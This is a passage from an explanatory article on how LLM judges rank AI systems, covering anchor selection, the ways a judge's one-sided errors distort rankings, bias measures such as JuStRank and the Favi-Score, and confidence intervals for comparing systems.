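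The benefit of comparing all pairs of systems varies with the judge. Gao and colleagues ranked 18 systems on Arena-Hard's prompts using simple comparisons, either between all pairs or between each system and an anchor, GPT-4-0314. They measured how well each ranking agreed with Arena's using tau.

| Judge | Anchor | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.76 | 0.82 |
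| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.58 | 0.69 |

With the two strongest judges, the results of using one reference system and comparing all pairs differ by two or three pairs of systems, and neither method is consistently better. The other three judges did clearly better when all pairs were compared. Weaker judges make more errors, and these are more likely to cancel out when each system has 17 opponents.

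### Choosing opponents as results come in

A tournament can also save comparisons by choosing informative opponents, as many chess tournaments do. Xu and colleagues' version, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), adds systems to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new system meets a randomly chosen system that already has a place in the ranking, on every prompt.
2. A Bradley–Terry model estimates the new system's strength from the result.
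3. The next opponent is the system with the closest estimated strength that it hasn't met yet.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the new system has met about $\log_2 s$ opponents, where $s$ is the number of systems already in the ranking.

This rule works like looking up a word in a dictionary, where you open it somewhere and then move closer to the word. Ranking 20 systems this way takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for all pairs and 19 for comparing every other system with one anchor. Adding a new system to a ranking of 72 systems takes 7 opponents.

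In repeated tests on random subsets of the 20 systems, without the length correction, SWIM agreed with Arena's ranking almost exactly as well as the full tournament did, and better than AlpacaEval did. SWIM is harder to run than comparisons against an anchor, because the judge can't start on the next pairing until the previous one is finished. The systems also meet different opponents, so their plain win rates aren't comparable and the ranking depends on the Bradley–Terry model.

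### Strong and weak anchors

Most benchmarks use an anchor anyway, so it matters which system they choose. Gao and colleagues noticed that most strong judges agreed less with Arena as the anchor got stronger. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a much larger scale.

They used the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, of which 500 are difficult requests, such as software and mathematics problems, and 250 are creative writing requests. Five judges (DeepSeek-v3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3) compared all 231 pairs of 22 systems on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Because they had results for every pair, they could treat any of the 22 systems as the anchor and see what ranking it would have produced.

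They compared each of these rankings with the same judge's ranking from all pairs and with Arena's human ranking from September 2025. The table gives the taus for some of the anchors, with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge.

| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.5 (Preview) | 0.913 | 0.495 |
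| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.381 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

o3 was the strongest system and the worst anchor. It put 21 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the all-pairs ranking, whereas Gemma 3 27B, a system of middling strength, did so for only 5. Measured against human votes, o3 as the anchor gave the right order for about 66% of pairs, and Qwen3 32B for 79%. o3 was also the worst anchor for the other four judges, by both measures.

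The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor anchor for DeepSeek-v3 and both Qwen3 judges, but better than average for both GPT-OSS judges. The effect was clearer in a repeat on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 systems and DeepSeek-v3 as the judge. With Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, as the anchor, the ranking had a tau of 0.600 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.964 for Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the family from which AlpacaEval takes its anchor, had the second-lowest tau, 0.782.

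Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the best and worst of 22 anchors differed by 0.16 to 0.30 in their tau with the human ranking. The best and worst of five judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs. Comparing 22 anchors with only five judges makes anchors look more important than they are, but the standard deviations are also similar, at 0.04 to 0.07 for anchors and about 0.07 for judges.

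On average, however, using a single anchor did little harm. The tau between DeepSeek-v3's ranking and human votes averaged 0.480 with one anchor, compared with 0.495 with all pairs. Some anchors gave a higher tau than all pairs did, including Qwen3 32B at 0.581. This is probably luck, so it would be a mistake to choose Qwen3 32B as an anchor for that reason.

### Why the strongest system is a poor anchor

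If o3 gives a better answer than both A and B, knowing this doesn't help to decide between A and B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two systems if they get different verdicts against the anchor. With $N$ prompts, $M$ systems and $v_{i,a}$ for system $a$'s verdict on prompt $i$, the anchor's informativeness is

$$I = \frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a<b}\mathbb{1}[v_{i,a} \neq v_{i,b}].$$

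It is the share of informative cases among all combinations of a prompt and a pair of systems.

If the judge only names a winner and $k$ of the 21 other systems beat the anchor on a prompt, then the two systems get different verdicts in $k(21-k)$ of the 210 pairs among those 21. That share is 0% if the anchor beats all the others, 18% if two systems beat it, and 52% if ten do. Even an anchor in the middle therefore leaves almost half the pairs undecided on each prompt.

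Five-step verdicts can be a little more informative, because they distinguish a slight loss from a clear one. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, o3 Mini was the most informative anchor at 61.1%, compared with 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 45.5% for o3. Differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the anchors reproduced the all-pairs ranking. But Gemma 3 27B, the anchor that reproduced that ranking best, was less informative than 12 others.

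The figure for o3 also makes it look like a better reference than it is. o3 beat all the other systems on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those prompts counted as partly informative, but they didn't help to order the other systems, because the team's rankings ignored whether a loss was slight or clear.

### How many prompts an anchor needs

Uninformative prompts increase the number of prompts needed to show that one system is better than another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated this for a sign test, which drops the prompts on which A and B get the same verdict against the anchor and counts how often A does better on the rest. Let $p$ be A's share of wins on these informative prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting A's lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a standard approximation gives

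$$n = \frac{\left(1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.55$, this comes to 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of prompts.

| A's win rate on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
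| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

A 55% win rate is a small lead. With o3 Mini as the anchor, it means A does better on about 34% of all prompts, B does better on 27%, and they tie on 39%. Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750 prompts, which is too few to detect such a lead reliably with any of the 22 anchors but enough to detect a 60% win rate, even with o3. The totals are approximate because they use an anchor's average informativeness over all pairs, and two similar systems may tie more often than the average pair.

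A test that accounts for the size of each win needs fewer prompts. In a simulation based on the study's verdicts, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test needed 930 prompts to detect a five-point lead with an anchor of average informativeness, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Even 930 is more than the benchmark has.

Using more prompts helps ordinary anchors but may not make up for a bad one. As the number of prompts increased from 50 to 750, the average anchor's agreement with human votes rose, and at around 600 prompts it was nearly as high as the all-pairs ranking's. With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still far below that level at 750 prompts.

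Using more anchors also helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the ranking from a single randomly chosen anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking in this test. Adding the other 21 anchors can raise this by at most 0.08, while using o3 as the single anchor lowers it by 0.10.

### When to use an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an anchor where possible. With two or three systems, comparing all pairs takes no more verdicts than comparing each system with an outside anchor. With more systems, people often don't need a full ranking. Someone who has developed a training method, a cheaper version and an improved version may only want to know whether the method beats the standard one and whether the improvement helps. Direct comparisons of those two pairs answer both questions. If all the other systems are naturally compared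 with one system, it can serve as the anchor, but the results then only support claims about how each of the others compares with it.

For a leaderboard that needs a full ranking, they suggest choosing an anchor of medium strength, using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest systems. A small trial can then check the choice. In their data, estimates of an anchor's informativeness from 10 prompts correlated at 0.86 or higher with the values from all 750. Comparing all 22 systems on 10 prompts takes 2,310 verdicts, about a seventh as many as one full run with an anchor. They also want leaderboards to publish the anchor's informativeness with the ranking.

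"Middling" here means relative to the systems in the ranking, so someone comparing only the best current systems needs a strong anchor. The right anchor also changes as systems improve. Arena described GPT-4-0314 as a "strong baseline" when it introduced Arena-Hard, but in Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the data, the top ten systems all average at least 0.66 against it on a scale from 0 to 1, and o1-mini leads with 0.79. An anchor that loses to nearly every new system eventually becomes as uninformative as one that always wins. Replacing it means comparing the old systems with the new anchor too, since win rates against different anchors aren't comparable. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard hasn't changed since December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, so this problem hasn't come up there lately.

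## Why can a judge that is accurate on single responses rank systems badly?

A short formula shows when a judge's errors change the order of two systems. Suppose system A gives the better response to a share $w$ of the prompts and system B to the rest. The judge wrongly picks B on a share $a$ of the prompts where A is better, and wrongly picks A on a share $b$ of those where B is better. According to the judge, A's win rate is then

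$$\hat{w} = w(1-a) + (1-w)b.$$

The first term is the wins that A keeps, and the second is the wins it gains by mistake. If both error rates equal $e$, the formula becomes

$$\hat{w} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A's lead shrinks, but it stays positive as long as $e$ is below one half. So a judge that errs equally often in both directions will order two systems correctly, given enough prompts, even if it is only slightly better than a coin flip.

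Here are two invented judges that compare A and B on 2,000 prompts. A is better on 1,100 of them, so $w = 0.55$.

| | Judge with even errors | Judge with one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 1,300 (65%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| A's wins given to B | 385 | 200 |
| B's wins given to A | 315 | 0 |
| A's wins according to the judge | 1,030 (51.5%) | 900 (45%) |

The less accurate judge correctly ranks A first, while the more accurate one ranks B first. Adding prompts only makes the second judge's wrong order look more certain, because its estimate settles at 45%.

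A sufficiently accurate judge always ranks two systems correctly. If A is the better system and its true win rate against B is $w$, A still comes out ahead when every error favors B, as long as the judge's accuracy is above $1.5 - w$. That threshold is 95% for a true win rate of 55%, and 98% for a true win rate of 52%. Current judges are well below this on open-ended questions. *Reliability without Validity* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest agreement with human experts on MT-Bench, at 85.1% excluding ties. If the experts were always right, that accuracy would guarantee the correct order only when the better system wins more than about 65% of the prompts. For closer systems, whether the order is correct depends on how many of the judge's errors favor each system.

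With three or more systems, the ranking can go wrong even if the judge's errors are balanced between the two systems in every pair. Suppose the judge often errs when comparing systems A and C but rarely errs on the other pairs.

| | True win rate | Judge's error rate | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52% | 0% | 52% |
| A against C | 80% | 30% | 62% |
| B against C | 75% | 0% | 75% |

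The judge gets the winner of each pair right. But A's average win rate falls from 66% to 57%, while B's stays at 61.5%, so B ranks first.

One-sided errors are likely because a system's responses have a lot in common. If a chatbot puts headings in most of its answers and the judge scores headings too highly, the judge will make the same error in that chatbot's favor hundreds of times.

### Do response-level tests find the best judges for ranking?

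Gera and colleagues compared how well ten judges (eight reward models and two LLMs) ranked systems with how well they did on RewardBench. The judges that did better on RewardBench weren't always better at ranking systems. The comparison is imperfect, because the LLM judges had slightly different instructions in the two tests. Developers of reward models also try to do well on RewardBench, so some newer models may fit that test too closely and have scores that overstate how well they judge responses in general.

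Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They ordered their twelve judges by quality in three ways:

- how closely the judge's ranking of 18 systems matches Arena's
- how often the judge picks the response that a person preferred, in several collections of human choices
- how closely the judge's ranking of 22 systems matches a ranking calculated from one of these collections, called AlpacaFarm

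On AlpacaFarm, the second and third methods used the same prompts, responses and human choices, and differed only in whether the team combined the choices into a ranking. Yet they ordered the judges substantially differently. The first and third methods gave similar orders, although they used different systems and prompts. If the third method were just noisier than the second, it probably wouldn't agree so well with the first. More likely, ranking systems and judging responses are partly different skills.

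The first method also ranked the judges fairly similarly on different prompts. The Spearman correlation between their ranks on AlpacaEval's prompts and on Arena-Hard's is about 0.90, calculated from the ranks the paper lists (its text gives 0.98). Qwen2.5-72B moved the most, from eighth to fourth.

Some response-level tests were better than others at predicting how well judges rank systems. LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which response follows the instructions, has one part with responses from real systems and another with responses written to mislead judges. The ranking of judges on the part with real systems' responses was closer to the system-level rankings. This makes sense, because a judge that is fooled by unusual tricks may still do well on the responses that real systems write.

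Response-level tests don't agree with each other either. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and ordered them by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judge and the human label agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each verdict occurs in the judge's output and in the human labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum shift as 14. Minimax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three tests.

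One reason is that the judges were nearly tied on MT-Bench, where their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, so a small difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, their kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The tests also measure different things, since MT-Bench's labels record which answer experts preferred and JudgeBench's record which answer is objectively correct. The study didn't rank any systems, so we can't tell from it which of the three tests best predicts system-level quality. But a judge's measured accuracy on single responses depends heavily on which responses and labels one uses.

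Han and Kim found a closer link between a judge's accuracy on single responses and the quality of its ranking. Five judges compared the responses in 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems, and each battle had a human vote. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the voters on single battles and on the ranking.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa, single battles | Kendall's tau, ranking |
|---|---|---|
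| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The judges that agreed better with voters on single battles also ranked the systems better. So a response-level test on the right data can be informative, though five judges is a very small sample. The table also shows that a judge can rank systems well despite agreeing poorly with voters on single battles. The kappas are lower partly because the study left out battles that voters had called a tie but kept the judges' ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement.

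Han and Kim tested whether random errors could explain these taus. They simulated judges with the same tie rates and the same rates of agreement with voters, but with the disagreements placed at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range that contained 95% of the simulated taus. With only nine systems, though, tau is too imprecise to show whether the real errors were random. When Han and Kim grouped the systems by developer, they did find that all five judges rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did.

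### System bias in JuStRank

Gera and colleagues measured such patterns for each system separately. Let $WR_p(a,b)$ be the share of prompts on which judge $p$ scores system $a$ above system $b$, leaving out ties, and let $WR_g(a,b)$ be the share of human votes that $a$ won against $b$, also without ties. The judge's bias towards system $a$ is the average difference over its opponents:

$$B_a^p = \frac{1}{|O_a|}\sum_{b \in O_a}\left(WR_p(a,b) - WR_g(a,b)\right),$$

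where $O_a$ is the set of systems that $a$ met in the human data. A positive value means that the judge overrates the system compared with voters. Since one system's win is another's loss, a judge can't overrate them all.

Many judges are decisive, meaning that they report more extreme win rates than humans do. This formula would make such a judge seem biased towards every strong system and against every weak one, even if it applied the same rule to all of them. Gera and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each judge to predict the judge's win rate from the human one, and replaced $WR_g$ with the curve's prediction. In the invented example below, the curve makes human win rates moderately more extreme.

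| Opponent | Human win rate | Win rate predicted by the curve | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| C | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 35% | 45% |

The correction reduces the judge's bias towards the system from (15 + 15 + 5)/3, or about 12 percentage points, to (7 + 13 + 10)/3 = 10 points. Most of the bias remains because the judge scores this system higher than its usual exaggeration would explain.

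Many judges shared the same biases. Most of them strongly overrated Athene-70B, a chatbot from Nexusflow, and often ranked it first. They tended to underrate GPT-4-0613, which was 27th by human votes but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Some judges also favored the system built on their own model, but this wasn't consistent.

Gera and colleagues measured a judge's overall bias as the standard deviation of its corrected biases over all the systems. This is zero if the judge's average win rate for every system falls exactly on its curve. The table gives some examples, with tau for the ranking from a Bradley–Terry model.

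| Judge | Standard deviation of bias | Kendall's tau with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes-or-no probability | 6.1 points | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0–100 rating | 7.7 points | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, verbal grade | 7.9 points | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, verbal grade | 12.0 points | 0.72 |
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 13.8 points | 0.63 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, comparison with anchor | 14.0 points | 0.64 |

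Across the 48 judge set-ups, judges with more bias by this measure tended to rank systems worse. The correlation between bias and tau was −0.56, so differences in bias accounted for about 31% of the variation in tau. Some correlation was inevitable, because both numbers compare the judge with the same human votes, and a judge can't reverse a pair of systems without getting that pair's win rate wrong. Low bias also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no answers had the least bias of the 48 set-ups, but more than twenty others had a higher tau.

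### The Favi-Score

In the same year, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, proposed a different measure of what they call favoritism. It compares a judge's verdicts on two systems with human verdicts on the same responses, and looks only at the errors. Each error has a cost equal to its effect on the first system's margin, which is its number of wins minus its number of losses. Counting a loss as a win adds 2 to the margin. Counting a loss as a tie, or a tie as a win, adds 1. Errors that favor the second system have negative costs. The Favi-Score is the average cost per error:

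$$\Phi = \frac{\hat{M} - M}{E},$$

where $M$ is the margin according to humans, $\hat{M}$ is the margin according to the judge, and $E$ is the number of errors. It ranges from −2 to 2. In each of these examples from the paper, humans gave the first system 100 wins, 100 ties and 100 losses.

| Judge's errors | Number of errors | Favi-Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 losses counted as wins | 10 | 2 |
| 10 losses counted as ties | 10 | 1 |
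| 10 losses counted as wins, 10 wins as losses | 20 | 0 |
| 10 losses counted as wins, 10 wins as ties | 20 | 0.5 |

If the Favi-Score is zero, the judge's margin equals the human margin, so the judge ranks the two systems correctly however many errors it makes. Otherwise, the margin changes by $\Phi E$, the Favi-Score times the number of errors, so many slightly one-sided errors can add up to a large change. Von Däniken and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in concluding that judges with low Favi-Scores will tend to rank systems correctly whatever their accuracy. In another of their examples, a judge makes 480 errors in 1,000 comparisons and has a Favi-Score of only −0.104, which lowers the first system's margin by 50, from 300 to 250. If the human margin had been 40, the same change would have put the wrong system first.

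The two judges with 2,000 prompts at the start of this section have Favi-Scores of −0.2 and −2. The first judge makes 700 errors, which lower A's margin by 140, from 200 to 60. The second makes only 200 errors, but they lower the margin by 400, from 200 to −200. One needs both the Favi-Score and the number of errors to tell which judge gets the order right. Gera and colleagues' measure combines the two, since it reflects how far the errors move a system's win rates.

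The Favi-Score also counts it as favoritism when a judge picks a winner where humans saw a tie. Humans preferred one translation system, Online-W, on 24.1% of texts and another, JDExploreAcademy, on 18.6%, a margin of 5.5 points. COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality, had almost no ties. It scored Online-W higher on 57.5% of texts and JDExploreAcademy higher on 42.2%, a margin of 15.3 points. But when ties are left out, Online-W's win rate is nearly the same, 56% according to humans and 58% according to COMET-22.

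Von Däniken and colleagues calculated the Favi-Score for various automatic measures, most of them older than LLM judges, of chatbots, summaries and translations. All the measures favored some systems over others. Across pairs of systems, the size of the Favi-Score had a Spearman correlation of −0.01 with accuracy on single responses, so a measure's accuracy was almost unrelated to how one-sided its errors were. The correlation with whether the measure ranked the two systems correctly was −0.25, which is weak but in the expected direction.

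Favoritism doesn't always change a ranking. COMET-22 strongly disfavored the translation system M2M100, but humans also ranked that system last, so its rank couldn't fall. COMET-22 also disfavored a set of professional human translations, which fell from joint first place to well down the ranking.

### When the same score means different things

Some judges score each response instead of choosing between two. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) asked whether a given score from such a judge stands for the same quality whichever system produced the response. They studied XCOMET, the best automatic measure in WMT's 2023 comparison, on 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. Human experts had marked the errors in each translation and subtracted points for them, so ratings closer to zero are better. Translations with an XCOMET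 score of 0.7 had an average human rating of −5.2 when they came from Lan-BridgeMT, the best system, but −10.2 when they came from NLLB-Greedy, the worst.

The team first pooled the translations of all the systems and estimated the average human rating for each XCOMET score. This gives one shared curve, $f_G$, from XCOMET scores to human ratings. A system's expected deviation is the average rating the curve predicts for it minus the average rating humans gave it. A positive deviation means XCOMET overrates the system.

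| System | Human rating | Rating predicted from XCOMET | Expected deviation | Human rank | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 | −2.80 | −0.49 | 2 | 1 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.79 | −3.81 | −0.03 | 6 | 8 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | −4.58 | +2.00 | 15 | 12 |

The measure's overall system dependence is the largest deviation minus the smallest, here 1.996 − (−0.820) = 2.816. This is the worst case for any two systems, and it doesn't by itself determine how many places will change. ONLINE-A lost two places even though XCOMET's rating of it was almost perfectly accurate, because XCOMET overrated the two systems just behind it. A system's rank depends on how XCOMET's bias toward it compares with its bias toward the system's closest rivals.

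The best systems in the table have negative deviations and the worst has a large positive one. Random errors alone would produce some of this pattern. A high score is more likely to be a lucky error when it goes to a weak system than to a strong one, so a shared curve tends to overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. Part of the 2.816 may therefore reflect noise rather than unequal treatment. But this kind of noise brings systems closer together without changing their order, so it doesn't explain why NLLB-Greedy overtook three systems, including ONLINE-M, whose human rating was more than a point better.

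### Is a difference from human voters always an error?

All these measures assume that the human ratings are right. Von Däniken and colleagues acknowledge this for the Favi-Score, which measures favoritism only relative to a given set of human ratings. If most judges rank Athene-70B higher than Arena's voters do, the judges may be overrating it, the voters may be underrating it, or the two groups may just value different things.

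The judges and voters in *JuStRank* saw different prompts, so Athene-70B could also really have been one of the best systems on the judges' prompts. The agreement among so many judges doesn't show whether they are right about it, because they may share a preference that voters don't have.

Han and Kim ruled out the difference in prompts by having judges and voters compare the same responses. But they had only one vote per battle, so when a judge disagreed with a voter, they couldn't tell whether the judge was biased or the voter had made an odd choice. Averaging over the hundred or so votes for each pair of systems removes much of this noise, but not a preference that most voters share. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with voters more than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did. Han and Kim interpret this as a sign that Haiku's preferences are closer to those of Arena's voters, not that its verdicts are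 more correct.

Whether a difference between the judge and human voters counts as an error depends on what the ranking is for. If a company wants to know which chatbot the public will like, any consistent difference from voters is an error. But if it needs correct answers to technical questions, a judge that disagrees with voters may be better, provided the judge detects mistakes that voters miss.

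### Biased judges on questions with known answers

When the right answers are known, marking doesn't depend on taste. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of cell, and calculated the answers from a database of 45,441 devices. They tested six systems, all using the same model, Qwen3-14B. One answered from memory, four searched research articles in different ways, and one searched the articles and could also query the database in SQL. Three judges marked each answer as right or wrong, either with the answer key, with the material the system had retrieved, or with only the question and the answer.

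| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct verdicts | Kendall's tau with true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 99.4% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 88.4% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 84.9% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 55.2% | 0.07 |
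| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 49.2% | 0.20 |

More accurate judges mostly ranked the systems better, but not always. Qwen3-14B with the answer key made fewer errors than Claude Opus 5.5 with the retrieved material, yet its ranking was worse. Without any help, Qwen3-8B was less accurate than Qwen3-14B but had a higher tau. With only six systems, each of these differences in tau comes from a single pair of systems, so these examples don't establish how often this happens.

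The accuracy figures also look better than they are because only 20.4% of the answers were right. A judge that rejected every answer would be correct 79.6% of the time, but it would give all six systems the same score and so produce no ranking.

The judge's error rate varied widely between systems. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that just searched articles. As a result, it put the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of the true 52.6%. This didn't change the system's rank, because the next best system was right only 19.6% of the time. But with the same error rates, an SQL system that was right on just 10% of questions would have had a judged accuracy of about 50% and ranked above the best article-search system, whose judged accuracy could have been at most 28%.

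Batching the answers may have added to this unevenness. Han and colleagues hid the systems' names but gave Claude Opus 5.5 the answers in batches, most of which contained answers from only one system. Judging 25 similar answers in a row could have made it more consistently lenient or strict towards that system than if the answers had been mixed.

Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the SQL system's accuracy much better when it could see the database queries and their results. With this information, it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones. It misjudged about a quarter of the answers, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so the judged accuracy was 0.526 × 0.758 + 0.474 × 0.260 = 52.2%, close to the true 52.6%.

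Qwen3-14B's errors didn't cancel in this way. Without the key or the retrieved material, it accepted 45.7% of all wrong answers, but 67.9% of the wrong answers that the system without search had given from memory. It ranked that system first, although the system was the worst of the six, with only 4.2% of its answers right.

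## Can judges tell systems of similar quality apart, and how many responses does it take?

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of what people might ask, so a system's average score would differ slightly with other prompts. The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. If a system's scores on $K$ prompts have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{K}$. The usual 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

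To compare two systems, one needs the standard error of the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each prompt and treating these differences as the data. This gives

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' scores across prompts. Most systems do worse on hard prompts, so $r$ is usually positive and the standard error shrinks. If both systems' scores vary equally and $r = 0.5$, pairing them is as good as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller's own example puts the gain lower, but the formula gives this result.) In favorable cases, pairing can reveal differences several times smaller, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025).

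Suppose A averages 7.3 and B averages 7.1 on 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 for each and a correlation of 0.6.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's average | 7.3 | 7.12 to 7.48 |
| B's average | 7.1 | 6.92 to 7.28 |
| Difference, ignoring the pairing | 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| Difference, using the pairing | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.36 |

The last row shows that the judge can separate A and B, even though their intervals overlap. Requiring intervals not to overlap is too strict a test even without pairing. Two equally wide intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the interval of the difference already excludes zero at a gap of 2.77.

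### The bootstrap

There is no such simple formula for the uncertainty of a system's rank or of a judge's tau. The bootstrap estimates it by simulation:

1. Draw $K$ prompts at random from the $K$ in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the systems' scores on each drawn prompt, so that the pairing stays intact.
3. Recompute the ranking, or whatever other result is of interest.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

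*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) compared programs that search research papers for the passages a chatbot needs to answer questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the chatbot's answers to 98 questions from 0 to 10. The team tested three of the programs both with and without an added keyword search.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
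| Simple RAG, with keyword search minus without | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.79 |
| Mem0, with keyword search minus without | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Theoria, with keyword search minus without | 0.20 | −0.02 to 0.44 |
| Mem0 minus Simple RAG, both with keyword search | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.22 |

Keyword search improved the scores of Simple RAG and Mem0, but the last row gives no reason to rank one above the other.

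Both methods assume that the prompts are independent. MT-Bench's follow-up questions break this assumption, so its 160 answers carry less information than answers to 160 separate prompts would. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The bootstrap can account for such groups by drawing each MT-Bench question together with its follow-up, or each DROP passage together with all its questions.

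### How many battles it takes

For a win rate near 50%, the number of battles at which a 95% interval just excludes 50% is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A true win rate of 55% requires $0.9604/0.05^2 \approx 384$ battles if the judge makes no mistakes. But a judge that errs on 35% of prompts, equally often in both directions, shrinks this win rate to 51.5%, as the formula for even errors showed. The required number is then $0.9604/0.015^2$, or about 4,270.

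| True win rate | No errors | 15% errors | 35% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 196 | 1,067 |
| 55% | 384 | 784 | 4,268 |
| 52% | 2,401 | 4,900 | 26,678 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of battles needed. These figures give only an even chance of a clear result, because the observed win rate falls below the expected one about half the time. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many battles, about 785 instead of 384. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that comparing both systems with an anchor instead of with each other takes even more prompts, because the two systems often get the same verdict against it.

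With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the judge that errs 35% of the time would have an even chance of a clear result only if the better system's true win rate were about 65%. Arena-Hard's two verdicts per prompt don't count as 1,000 separate battles, because both verdicts on a prompt are about the same two responses.

More prompts reduce noise but not one-sided errors. For the earlier judge that turned a true win rate of 55% into 45%, the interval narrows from about 43% to 47% after 2,000 prompts to about 44.3% to 45.7% after 20,000, and neither includes the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts on Arena battles can rank systems differently from the human votes on the same battles. It proposes intervals that account for the judge's errors, but estimating those errors requires some human labels.

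### More prompts or more judgments per prompt?

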